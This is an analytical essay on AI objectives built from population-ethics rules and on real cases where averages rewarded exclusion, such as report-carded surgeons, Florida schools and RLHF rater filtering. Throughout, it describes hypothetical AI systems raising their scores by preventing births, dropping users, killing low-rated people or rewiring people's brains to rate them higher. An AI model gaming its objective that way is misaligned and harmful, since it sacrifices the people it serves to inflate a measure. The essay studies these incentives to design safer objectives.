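Blackorby and colleagues reject the idea that adding a good life always improves the world if it harms nobody, which they think treats people who don't exist as if they had interests. They also prove that only critical-level rules with a positive critical level, including versions that give extra weight to the worse off, meet a short list of conditions. These include avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion and ranking options without regard to people the choice doesn't affect. An AI following such a rule could therefore compare its options without knowing how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

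But the critical-level rule discourages adding good lives that fall below the critical level, and that level is hard to set. A low one makes the rule prefer huge populations whose lives are only slightly above it, while a high one might put most people alive today below it. Like the average rule, the critical-level rule implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Arrhenius raises another problem, for cases where everyone is below the critical level. Suppose ten childless people are at 0.2. If they had ten children, the parents would enjoy having them and rise to 0.3, and the children would also be at 0.3. Everyone would be better off than anyone was before, and both the total and the average would be higher. But with a critical level of 0.5, the score would fall from −3 to −4. An AI maximising that score would have a reason to keep these people childless, against their interests.

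### Extra weight for the worse off

If the total neglects people who are hard to satisfy, a natural fix is to give more weight to people with low satisfaction, as prioritarianism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines it as adding up well-being after applying a function to each person's level that rises more and more slowly. A gain then counts for more the lower the person starts.

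The square root is a simple function of this kind. It turns the tenth person's 0.25 into 0.5 and leaves the others at 1.0, so the sum is 9.5 with the tenth person and 9 without. Summing square roots also eliminates the reward for removal in the variant with a guaranteed 2 units. There, the tenth person's 0.5 counts as about 0.71 and the others' 0.89 counts as 0.94 each, so the sum is about 9.19, still more than 9. If the guarantee covered all 4 units, the sum would fall to 8.35, and the rule would again reward removal.

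Taking square roots does less to prevent neglect. With 9 units, maximizing the total gives the tenth person nothing, while maximizing the sum of square roots gives them about a quarter of a unit. They need four times as much as each of the others but get a quarter as much, and end up at 0.06.

Parfit's 1991 lecture on this view made it popular among philosophers. He used a case from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having a healthy child and a sick one. If the family moves to the city, where treatment is available, the healthy child will be at 20 and the sick one at 10. In the suburbs, they will be at 25 and 9. The total favours the suburbs, so anyone who would move to the city must be giving extra weight to the sick child. Adding the square roots of these levels still favours the suburbs, by 8 to about 7.6, and so does adding their logarithms. How much the tenth person gets therefore depends a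 great deal on which function the designer picks.

Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is one argument for giving priority to the worse off rather than valuing equality in itself. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one way, even if nobody gains. Preventing the tenth person's birth would likewise be an improvement in one way, because it makes the group perfectly equal, whereas a sum of square roots adds no value for that equality.

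The definition above assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. Brown argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* (2007) that the simplest version fails once the population can change, and proposes several revisions. One difficulty is that summing square roots rewards spreading the same satisfaction over more people. One person at 1.0 scores 1, but four people at 0.25 score 2. Under the total rule, it took more than a trillion people at 0.01 to outweigh ten billion at 1.0. With square roots, it takes just over 100 billion.

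*The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* points out that the idea of priority doesn't require a sum, so a prioritarian could take an average. An AI that can affect births would then again be rewarded for preventing the tenth person's birth, because the average of the square roots is 0.95 with that person and 1.0 without.

### Only the worst-off person counts

The most extreme form of priority to the worse off judges an outcome by its worst-off member. Sen notes that people often attribute this rule to John Rawls, although Rawls applied it to goods such as income rather than to utility. A refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

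Once the tenth person exists, they receive more under the worst-off rule than under any other rule tested here. The AI gives them about 3.1 of the 10 units, which brings everyone to the same satisfaction level, about 0.77. But if the AI prevents the birth, the lowest satisfaction is 1.0. Preventing the birth therefore raises the AI's score by 0.23, compared with 0.075 under the average rule.

Under a worst-off rule, the reward for preventing the worst-off person's birth doesn't shrink as the population grows. In a population of a million, if one person would be at 0.1 and everyone else at 0.9, preventing that person's birth raises the minimum by 0.8 but the average by less than a millionth.

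The effect of a worst-off rule, like that of an average, depends on whether the score covers moments or lives. If the score is the lowest satisfaction among people now alive, killing the worst-off person raises it at once. If it is the lowest lifetime satisfaction, killing that person lowers it, but killing someone else can raise it. Suppose the worst-off person will have a lifetime total of 30. Someone else has had 60 so far, can expect 20 more, and uses resources that the AI can't withhold. If killing this second person brings the first up to 31, the score rises by 1. The victim's loss of 20 doesn't affect the score, because 60 is still far above the minimum.

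Arrhenius shows that ranking populations by their worst-off member avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. But under this rule, no number of excellent lives can make up for one that is slightly bad. A billion wonderful lives and one at −0.01 would be worse than a billion and one lives at 0.01. An AI following this rule would have to give up almost any good future that included one bad life.

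### Priority for groups

Group prioritarianism, a view dating from 2024, gives priority to groups rather than individuals. It is meant to explain why humanity shouldn't give way to artificial beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently. The score adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function such as the square root to each total, and then adds the results. If the artificial beings are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, maximizing the score gives humans 0.1% of the resources with the square root and half with the logarithm.

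This looks promising for a small group that is hard to satisfy. Suppose the tenth person forms one group and the other nine form another, and the score is the sum of the square roots of the two groups' totals. With 10 units to distribute, the AI scores highest by giving the tenth person 2 units. That puts the tenth person at 0.5 and each of the others at about 0.89, for a score of 3.54, compared with 3 if the tenth person is removed. The AI therefore has no reason to remove this person, and it gives them twice as much as it would under the total rule.

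The view gives some protection to groups that already exist, but none to a group that an AI could keep from ever starting. This is because it treats outcomes that contain different groups as incomparable, to stop an AI from improving its score by inventing new groups. If the tenth person would be the first member of their group, the view can't rank having them against not having them.

The view also doesn't protect people from others in their own group. Suppose two hard-to-satisfy people share 4 units. The first needs 4, and the second needs 8 and has a claim to 2. With 2 units each, their satisfaction levels are 0.5 and 0.25, for a group total of 0.75. If the AI prevents the second person's birth, the first gets all 4 units and the group total rises to 1.0.

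The ranking then depends on how the designer draws the groups. If everyone belongs to one group, the AI ranks outcomes by total well-being, and if each person is a separate group, it follows ordinary prioritarianism. One suggestion is to define groups by features that explain large differences in well-being, which might well pick out people with a particular disability. But a small group gets priority because its total is low, even if its members are well off. If the AI adds up the logarithms of the group totals, a 10% gain for the only member of one group counts as much as a 10% gain for everyone in a group of a million.

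### Why no rule avoids all of these problems

An argument adapted from a proof by Blackorby and colleagues shows why fixing one incentive tends to create another. It uses no negative numbers, so it applies to a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1.

1. Start with ten people at 1.0 and add 990 people at 0.01, without affecting the original ten. If every good life that harms nobody is an improvement, this is better.
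2. The average is now 0.0199. Replace this population with 1,000 people who are all at 0.02. The new population is equal and has a higher total and a higher average, so it seems better again.

Together, the two steps make 1,000 people at 0.02 better than ten at 1.0. The same argument works for any starting population and any low level above zero, so it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

A rule that avoids the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. Theodore Sider described, without endorsing, a rule that rejects the second. It counts the best-off person's satisfaction in full, the next person's at, say, 0.9 times, the next at 0.81 times, and so on. Adding a good life always raises this score, but the rule can rank an outcome with a lower total higher because the best-off have more. The average and critical-level rules reject the first step, so an AI that follows them can raise its score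 by preventing good lives.

The next table gives the scores for the original ten people, together with a serious objection to each rule.

| Rule | With the tenth person | Without | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9.25 | 9 | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Square roots, summed | 9.5 | 9 | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Sider's weights | 6.22 | 6.13 | Can favour inequality and a lower total |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 4.25 | 4.5 | Sadistic Conclusion |
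| Average | 0.925 | 1.0 | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Square roots, averaged | 0.95 | 1.0 | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Lowest satisfaction | 0.77 | 1.0 | One slightly bad life outweighs any number of excellent ones |

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that any rule that ranks every pair of populations by welfare alone has at least one of the four defects in the right-hand column, provided it meets two modest conditions. First, a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. Second, if adding some people makes things worse, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad.

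The total rule also implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to defend it. The rule ranks ten billion people at 1.0 below a billion people in agony at −5 together with slightly more than 1.5 trillion at 0.01. His 2011 theorem replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a condition only slightly stronger than a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and still no rule meets all five of its requirements.

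One could deny some of the assumptions behind these theorems. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, examines the assumption that a finite series of small steps can connect any two levels of welfare. He discusses Roger Crisp's example of an oyster whose mildly pleasant life can be as long as you like. Each extra day makes its life a little better, but many people think it could never be as good as the composer Joseph Haydn's. A rule that puts goods such as love and autonomy ahead of any amount of mild pleasure satisfies all the conditions of the 2011 theorem. Thornley then proves versions of the theorems about risky choices that apply even to rules like this. For an AI that scores satisfaction on an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the assumption holds anyway, because a finite number of small steps connects any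 two points on the scale.

### What this means for an AI's objective

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these results to AI. He argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome, and proposes building uncertainty into the objective. His examples include ordinary decisions. A system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children.

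Eckersley argues that having an AI learn its objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem if it still learns a complete ranking, because the theorems apply to that ranking too. People's answers contain the same conflicts, and someone who approved each step of the argument above would have approved the Repugnant Conclusion without noticing. He adds that learning from people alive now may commit an AI to something like a person-affecting view, since nobody else gives feedback. Mixing the total and the average in fixed proportions does not help either, because a mixture that seems sensible for today's population could let the total far outweigh the average in a much larger one.

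Some philosophers would accept one of the bad implications. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into an AI while there is so little agreement about which to accept. That is a reasonable worry, but the theorems don't show that all the defects are equally dangerous. They show that every complete ranking goes wrong in some possible choice, which a particular AI may never face. A hospital system can't create a trillion people, so it can't act on the total's worst implication. But it may well be able to influence whether a few patients with expensive needs are born, and the average would reward it for preventing those births.

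## Exclusion in practice: software users, pupils and patients

A hospital can change which patients its average includes by turning people away, even if it has no influence over births. Software can also lose users who get poor results and give up on it, without anyone turning them away. Either way, the people who drop out of the average are still alive and often no better off.

Attrition happens when people leave because the service is poor, even if nobody intends them to. Selection happens when someone whose score depends on an average influences who is counted in it. Attrition needs no foresight, so even a very simple system can cause it. Selection is closer to what an AI maximizing an average might do, and the best evidence of selection comes from surgeons and schools.

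### Users who give up on a product

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, begin with a speech recognizer that makes more mistakes with minority accents. People with those accents become discouraged and stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and may serve them even worse. Their model of this process repeats four steps:

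1. The developers train the system to have the lowest average loss over its current users.
2. Each user stays or leaves, and users are more likely to leave the worse the system serves them.
3. A fixed number of new users arrives from each group.
4. The developers retrain the system on whoever is there now.

One simulation starts with two groups of 1,000 users, and 1,000 more join each group every round. The system sorts items into two classes, and users leave in proportion to its errors, so a group with 20% errors loses 20% of its members. The system starts close to a sorting rule that works well for both groups. The rule that works best for one group is right only half the time for the other.

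By chance, one group soon has slightly fewer users. The retrained system then fits the other group a little better, and more users in the smaller group leave. In most runs, the system's accuracy for the smaller group falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from that group.

The smaller group doesn't disappear, because newcomers keep arriving. Each group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, at 1,000 divided by its error rate. Two groups with 20% errors would settle at 5,000 users each. If errors then rose to 50% for one group and fell to 1% for the other, they would settle at 2,000 and 100,000. Average accuracy among users would rise from 80% to 98%, and the number of users would grow about tenfold. But average accuracy among newcomers, half of whom come from each group, would fall from 80% to 74.5%.

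### Equal service can be unstable

Hashimoto and colleagues show that a system that serves two groups equally well can stop doing so, even in a very simple case. Half the users want a setting at −1 and half want it at 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. The setting with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. The share of users who stay is e to the power of minus their loss, so 37% of each group stays.

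If one group becomes slightly larger, the best setting moves towards it, so its members become a little more likely to stay and the others a little more likely to leave. If the setting didn't move, 37% of the gap in numbers would carry over to the next round. The move adds another 74% of the gap, so the gap grows by about 10% each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test of stability. It compares how much a change in the mix of users can increase a group's loss with how much of that increase arrivals and departures can absorb. Here the first number is 4 and the second is about 3.4, so equal service is unstable.

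Eventually the system gives one group exactly the setting it wants. That group then has a loss of 0. The other group has a loss of 4, so only 2% of its users stay from one round to the next. The average loss among current users has fallen from 1 to almost 0, while the average loss among newcomers has doubled to 2.

Using the plain distance instead of its square makes things worse, because the best setting jumps to the larger group's preference as soon as that group has one more user than the other. No pattern of users staying and leaving can make equal service stable.

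### A test with autocomplete

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training a model to minimize the loss for the worst-off group above a chosen size. The method ignores examples with small losses and gives extra weight to those with large losses, so the developers don't need to know who belongs to which group. In the sorting simulation, it keeps accuracy at about 80%.

They also tested the new method with 1,000 online workers. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five proportions. For each mixture, they trained one system to minimize the average loss and another with the new method. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

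The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time, because running a real service for many rounds would have cost too much. The new method raised satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of users staying each round from 0.7 to 0.85. It slightly lowered both figures for Standard American English. A user stays for 3.3 rounds on average when the share is 0.7 and 6.7 rounds when it is 0.85, so a modest improvement in satisfaction could double the size of the group.

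The experiment measured what people said after a short task in a dialect the researchers had assigned them. It is good evidence that how a system is trained affects each group's satisfaction, but weaker evidence about how many people would leave.

The worst-case method helps here because training can change the system but not who uses it. If an AI could choose its users, scoring it on the worst-served ones would strongly reward it for getting rid of them, as with the worst-off rule.

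### Fairness rules that equalize the wrong thing

Developers often try to protect smaller groups by requiring a system to treat groups equally in some measurable way. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, tested four such rules in a similar model, where a system accepts people whose scores are above a cutoff. Three of the rules failed to keep the groups in proportion:

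- the same cutoff for both groups;
- the same share of each group accepted;
- the same share of unqualified people accepted in each group.

If people leave because of errors and one group starts out with more of them, that group's share of the users keeps shrinking under all three rules. When equal numbers arrive from each group, the groups' final relative sizes depend only on how fast people leave. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other leave each round, the first group ends up twice as large. In some simulations, a group became a small minority even though more newcomers came from it.

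The fourth rule requires equal error rates, which keeps the groups in proportion because errors drive people away in this version of the model. The rule might not help if people left because the system had rejected them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalize whatever makes people leave, but developers often don't know what that is. A system can also satisfy the fourth rule by making more errors for the group it serves better.

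Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on real census-type income data, but the data did not record anyone leaving a service, so they had to assume how people would react. Neither their study nor the one by Hashimoto and colleagues followed the users of a real product over time.

More recent theory suggests other ways developers could miss the problem. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training can produce a system that has mostly learned the majority's traits, and gives a minimum amount of further training needed to correct this. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) covers predictions that change people's behaviour. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the developers' own data seem to confirm that the app works.

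Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study systems that get outcome data only for the people they accept, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Retraining on this data alone can introduce errors, and the usual guarantee that repeated retraining will stabilize no longer holds.

### Raters who disagree

Exclusion can also happen before a system has any users. Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means asking people to rate answers and rewarding the model for answers that raters like. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging the ratings treats disagreement as noise. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style then gets a model that is wrong for them on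 all three.

Many developers go further and drop some raters altogether, because some people click through the task without reading it. This is meant to improve the data, but it can also remove dissenters, even if nobody intends it, because their ratings can look as unusual as those of careless raters. Hashimoto and colleagues mention the same difficulty with giving extra weight to large losses, since an attacker's data can look like a minority's.

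*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the careless raters, or "spammers". In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 online workers answered questions about their work, and 40 were spammers.

On the second dataset, treating every rater as genuine classifies 81% of them correctly, and no filter did better. On the first, two filters helped a little when they removed only 2–4% of raters. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%. With more removed than that, all the filters eventually moved the average answer away from the genuine raters' average.

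The filters did badly partly because they assume that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers looked much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer often agrees with others, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and drop someone with a sincere minority opinion.

*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a way to tell the two apart by letting groups of raters have different correct answers. In tests where the researchers knew how reliable each rater was, its reliability estimates had a 0.81 correlation with the true values and were about equally accurate for majority and minority raters. It works less well when very few minority raters have seen an item.

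In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts related to gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling the disagreements, and measured the effects on the models.

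| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The last row is hard to interpret because requiring full agreement discards about 85% of the answers, and a model might do badly simply from having so little training data. The second and fourth rows make a better comparison because both leave a single rating for each answer. The average includes everybody's opinion and works much better. Another language model scored the toxicity, and the study didn't measure whether the dissenting raters were more satisfied with the results.

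There is still a case for some filtering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without having a real opinion, and counting those answers doesn't represent anyone. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency seems a better reason than disagreement for excluding someone, since a person can hold an unpopular view consistently. But changes this large also give whoever chooses the filter a lot of influence over what the model learns.

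Filtering by agreement doesn't always narrow the range of topics. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a strict filter that kept 1,871 of 54,236 examples, about 3.45%. These still covered 184 of 200 clusters of similar content, compared with 187 for a random sample of the same size. However, a set of examples can cover every topic and still contain only the majority's opinion on each.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

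In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. Pennsylvania did the same in November 1992, and by then both states were also publishing figures for individual surgeons. A surgeon could improve these figures by operating better or by avoiding patients who were likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 people who each have a 2% risk of dying and 10 who each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is 3.8%. The surgeon then turns the ten sickest away and operates instead on 20 healthy people, who each have a 2% risk of dying with or without surgery. The expected death rate falls to 2%, and the number of operations rises from 100 to 110. If the ten sickest each have a 30% risk of dying without surgery, expected deaths among all 120 people rise from 4.2 to 5.2.

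Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that don't appear in the records. Even if the adjustment is right on average, results vary more for very sick patients, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured how ill patients already were by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

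They also looked at everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but a heart attack is an emergency, so patients are usually treated wherever they arrive. The report cards should therefore have had little effect on who was in this larger group.

| | Bypass patients | All heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Change in previous year's hospital spending, 1990–94, New York and Pennsylvania | −7.0% | +8.5% |
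| The same, all other states | +0.1% | +9.4% |
| Estimated effect of report cards on deaths within a year | about 1 percentage point lower | about 0.45 points higher, marginally significant |

Bypass patients in the two states were a healthier group than before, while the health of heart-attack patients changed much as it did elsewhere. Deaths fell among people who had the operation but not across the whole group who might have needed it.

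A heart-attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All of the increase was among patients who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from 9.4%, and the rate of further heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not clearly change in another.

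Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at bypass patients, but attribute it to surgeons choosing healthier people. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. But other surveys found that the report cards had little effect on decisions.

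Healthcare Economist's *do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) notes that patients also choose their hospitals, which makes the surgeons' part harder to isolate. Dranove and colleagues found that some of this sorting was probably useful, with more of the sickest patients going to teaching hospitals. Sorting between hospitals could explain why one hospital's patients became healthier, but not why bypass patients across the two states became healthier while heart-attack patients didn't.

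When they compared the two states only with neighbouring states, the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant, but sicker patients still did worse. They caution that they measured only the first few years, and that publishing results might do more good in the long run.

### Pupils whose scores don't count

Schools that are judged on their pupils' test results have a similar incentive. A school superintendent in Virginia said of that state's system, "It is actually to the school's advantage to drop slow learners". Schools can also keep such pupils but move them into a category that doesn't count towards the score.

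Florida introduced a new state test in the 1996–97 school year and used it to identify low-performing schools, leaving out the scores of pupils in most disability categories. Schools have little control over whether a pupil is classified as blind, but they have some discretion over categories such as learning disability.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils in six large Florida counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, using more than four million yearly records. They compared each pupil's classification before and after the test began. Their simplest estimate is that the test raised a pupil's chance of being in an excluded category by 5.6 percentage points.

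That estimate is probably much too high. The share of pupils in these categories was already rising before the test, from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% in 1995–96, and it reached only 10.8% by 1998–99. Once Figlio and Getzler allow for a trend, the estimate for better-off pupils falls from 3.6 points to about 1. The additional effect for pupils poor enough to qualify for free school lunches stays at 3.9 points. In the two counties where they also had earlier test scores, this additional effect falls from 3.4 to 1.6 points once they allow separate trends for poorer and better-off pupils.

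The grade in which pupils were excluded is more convincing evidence. Fourth grade was the first year the tests had consequences for the school. The next table shows the percentage of poorer pupils who were newly placed in an excluded category as they moved up a grade.

| Move between grades | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Second to third | 4.0 | 4.0 |
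| Third to fourth | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Fourth to fifth | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Only the increase on entering fourth grade was statistically significant, and better-off pupils showed no such increase. A general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities would be unlikely to affect only one grade. Pupils with low scores the year before were also more likely to be reclassified, especially in poor schools, which had more reason to worry about their results.

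Money is another possible explanation, since schools may get extra funds for pupils with disabilities. Earlier research by Julie Cullen found that this incentive accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in disability rates in Texas. But Florida made no major changes to this funding during the study period. Figlio and Getzler accept that some pupils may have needed special education all along and benefited from being reclassified. Even then, reclassifying them would have made the school's results look better than they were.

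They also describe two studies with similar findings. Cullen and Randall Reback studied sudden jumps in the rewards Texas offered its schools and found that schools responded by changing which pupils took the test. Brian Jacob found that after test-based accountability began in Chicago, low-achieving pupils in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education.

Chakrabarti and Schwartz studied a later Florida programme that gave pupils at failing schools vouchers to go elsewhere. They found that these schools put more pupils into categories that didn't count towards the school's grade. Labelling a pupil as disabled was riskier for the school, because a separate scholarship let any pupil in special education leave and take the funding with them.

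Counting pupils with disabilities doesn't entirely remove the incentive to reclassify pupils. A 2002 federal law required those with disabilities to meet the same standard as other groups. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would gain by labelling good pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled, because this would raise the disabled group's results.

### From schools and hospitals to a capable AI

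These cases make it more plausible that averages reward exclusion in practice, but they show little about what a capable AI would do. The software in the attrition models fits its current users without planning, and some of them leave as a side effect. A system that could predict who would leave might try hard to keep them if it were scored on total satisfaction, or let them go if it were scored on the average.

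Surgeons and head teachers plan, but they have professional duties, colleagues who might object and limited control over whom they serve. An AI might have fewer of these constraints. It might also be much better at helping people who are hard to satisfy, and would then gain less by excluding them. The effects of a few percentage points that researchers measured in hospitals and schools are therefore not a reliable estimate for an AI.

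In these cases, people were excluded from a service or a score, and nobody set out to kill anyone or prevent a birth. Turning away a heart patient can be fatal, but the surgeon benefits because the remaining patients are healthier, whether or not the one turned away dies. People's willingness to quietly reclassify a pupil is weak evidence about whether they, or an AI trained on a similar score, would do something far more drastic.

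### How to tell whether an average has improved by exclusion

Counting the people who are hardest to serve is a better test for exclusion than checking whether the average rises while the number of people in it falls. The second check is easier, but it would have missed the surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania, who did more operations overall, though none of the increase went to sicker patients. It would also have missed the software in the first simulation, which could gain far more users than it lost.

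Another sign is that the people who left had been less satisfied than the people who stayed. Suppose a service has 1,000 users with an average satisfaction of 0.70. The 200 least satisfied, who average 0.3, then leave. The other 800 had an average of 0.80, which rises to 0.82. The service can report a rise from 0.70 to 0.82, but it consists of two parts:

- the stayers' own improvement, 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02;
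- the effect of losing the others, which is the share who left times the gap between the two groups, 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.10.

Almost every business loses unhappy customers, so the second part will rarely be zero. It becomes a serious problem when it makes up most of the reported gain.

The most reliable check is to follow everyone who was there at the start. If the 200 users who left are now at 0.25, the average for the original 1,000 is 0.706, and nearly all of the gain disappears. If nobody knows how those 200 are doing, the average could be anywhere from 0.656 to 0.856, so nobody can claim that the original users are better off.

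Sometimes the missing answers can't change the conclusion. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports two studies of language models that help groups of people work together. The model in the second study got lower ratings for productivity. To check whether missing answers could explain this, the researchers filled in all the missing answers in both studies with the highest possible rating. The second model's average was still lower, at 3.99 compared with 4.15. To reverse the result, the missing answers in the second study would have had to average 5.65, which is above the scale's maximum of 5.

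The starting group should be one that the person or system being scored can't easily influence. For this reason, Dranove and colleagues used everyone with a heart attack. For software, it could be everyone who tried the product in a given month, including those who gave up after a day. For raters, it could be everyone who passed a check on whether they had read the question, whatever they answered.

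Tracking the starting group shows whether people were lost, but not whether anyone meant to lose them. When and where the losses happen can help show intent. Users who leave because of poor service should do so whether or not anyone is measuring performance. In Florida, the extra reclassifications came as pupils entered fourth grade, the first year their results counted for the school.

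## Repairing the score: who is counted and what a dead person scores

Tracking everyone who was there at the start shows whether an average has risen because people dropped out. A designer can build the same check into an AI's objective by making a list of people and averaging over everyone on it, whatever happens to them. The designer then has to decide when to make the list, how to add newcomers, and what score to give someone who has died or left.

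Hibbard's 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* is an early work that explicitly addresses these decisions. In its design, the AI observes society until it has an accurate model of each person. It then has each modelled person rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and chooses actions that lead to a high average rating.

### A list fixed when the AI starts

Suppose an AI serves ten people whose average rating is 0.7. It could raise the average by creating 90 people who are delighted with everything and give a rating of 1. If the newcomers count, the average rises to 0.97, although the AI has done nothing for the original ten. Hibbard avoids this by averaging only over the people who exist when the AI is created, so adding the newcomers leaves the average at 0.7.

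Hibbard holds people's values fixed for a similar reason. If the AI were scored on the ratings people will give in the future, it could raise its score by altering people. One of the book's drawings shows an AI operating on a man's brain so that the man rewards it whether or not it helps him. In Hibbard's design, people as they are today rate the future, so the AI gains nothing by making them easier to please.

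### How newcomers join

An AI with a fixed list of people serves fewer and fewer of them as they die, but Hibbard wants to update the list and the values mainly because people change. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to values that humanity had outgrown. In one approach he suggests, the current members decide by consensus who counts as human, and so who joins the list at the next step. They could admit beings created in some new way if they think those beings deserve to be represented.

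The members would be deciding whether a newcomer is human, and an honest answer wouldn't depend on the resources the newcomer would use. But if a newcomer would take resources from them, members can protect their share by voting no, and if consensus requires everyone to agree, one member can keep the newcomer out. People who are already excluded don't get a vote. Hibbard acknowledges the general risk of trusting collective judgement, and mentions that slavery lasted for most of a century after the US constitution established a democracy.

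Updating the list also brings back the incentive to create easily pleased people, so Hibbard adds a filter in a later chapter. After an action, the AI compares how the people who existed before it and the people who exist afterwards rate the events that followed. If the later people rate the same events more highly, the AI has changed the raters, and the action scores zero. In the example, the original ten people rate events at 0.7 and the enlarged population rates them at 0.97, so the filter gives the action a zero.

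Hibbard offers three versions. The strictest rejects an action if the ratings are higher at any later time. The second rejects it only if the ratings are higher on average, and the third only if they show a rising trend.

The filter doesn't distinguish between engineered contentment and ordinary change. If one child who rates events at 0.9 joins the ten people at 0.7, the average rises to about 0.72, which triggers the strictest version, though a child at 0.5 wouldn't trigger it. The filter also doesn't stop the AI from preventing the birth of someone who would be hard to satisfy, because the same people do the rating before and after.

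### What a dead person scores

Hibbard warns that an AI that removed the dead from its list might cause the deaths of people who give low ratings, so he keeps the dead on the list with a score of zero. The next table compares this with some alternatives, showing the average in the ten-person example after the AI kills the tenth person.

| What the AI enters for a dead person | AI decides all shares (average before: 0.925) | Tenth person keeps 2 units (average before: 0.85) |
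|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it divides by nine | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The person's last satisfaction | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the AI decides everyone's share, scoring the dead person as zero means that the killing lowers the average instead of raising it. But if the tenth person has a claim to 2 units, killing them still raises the average, from 0.85 to 0.9. When the list of people counted is fixed and the dead score zero, the average rewards the same killings as the total.

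People already at zero, like the tenth person when there are only 9 units to share, get no protection. Even a tiny benefit to the others, such as a shorter queue, would make killing them worthwhile.

Scoring a dead person at their last level of satisfaction is worse. Killing someone then doesn't lower the score, so any gain to the others is a reason to do it. The AI could also gain by killing people when they are most satisfied. If someone is at 0.95 today and would decline to 0.6, killing them now keeps their score at 0.95 permanently.

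A negative score gives more protection. If a dead person scores z, killing someone raises the AI's score only when G is more than u − z. With z at −1, killing the tenth person in the variant would raise the AI's score only if the others gained more than 1.5, and they gain only 1. But people die of other causes too, and the AI would put great effort into delaying those deaths. Keeping one dying person alive for a year at 0.05 would add 1.05 points, more than raising five people from 0.8 to 1.0 for that year.

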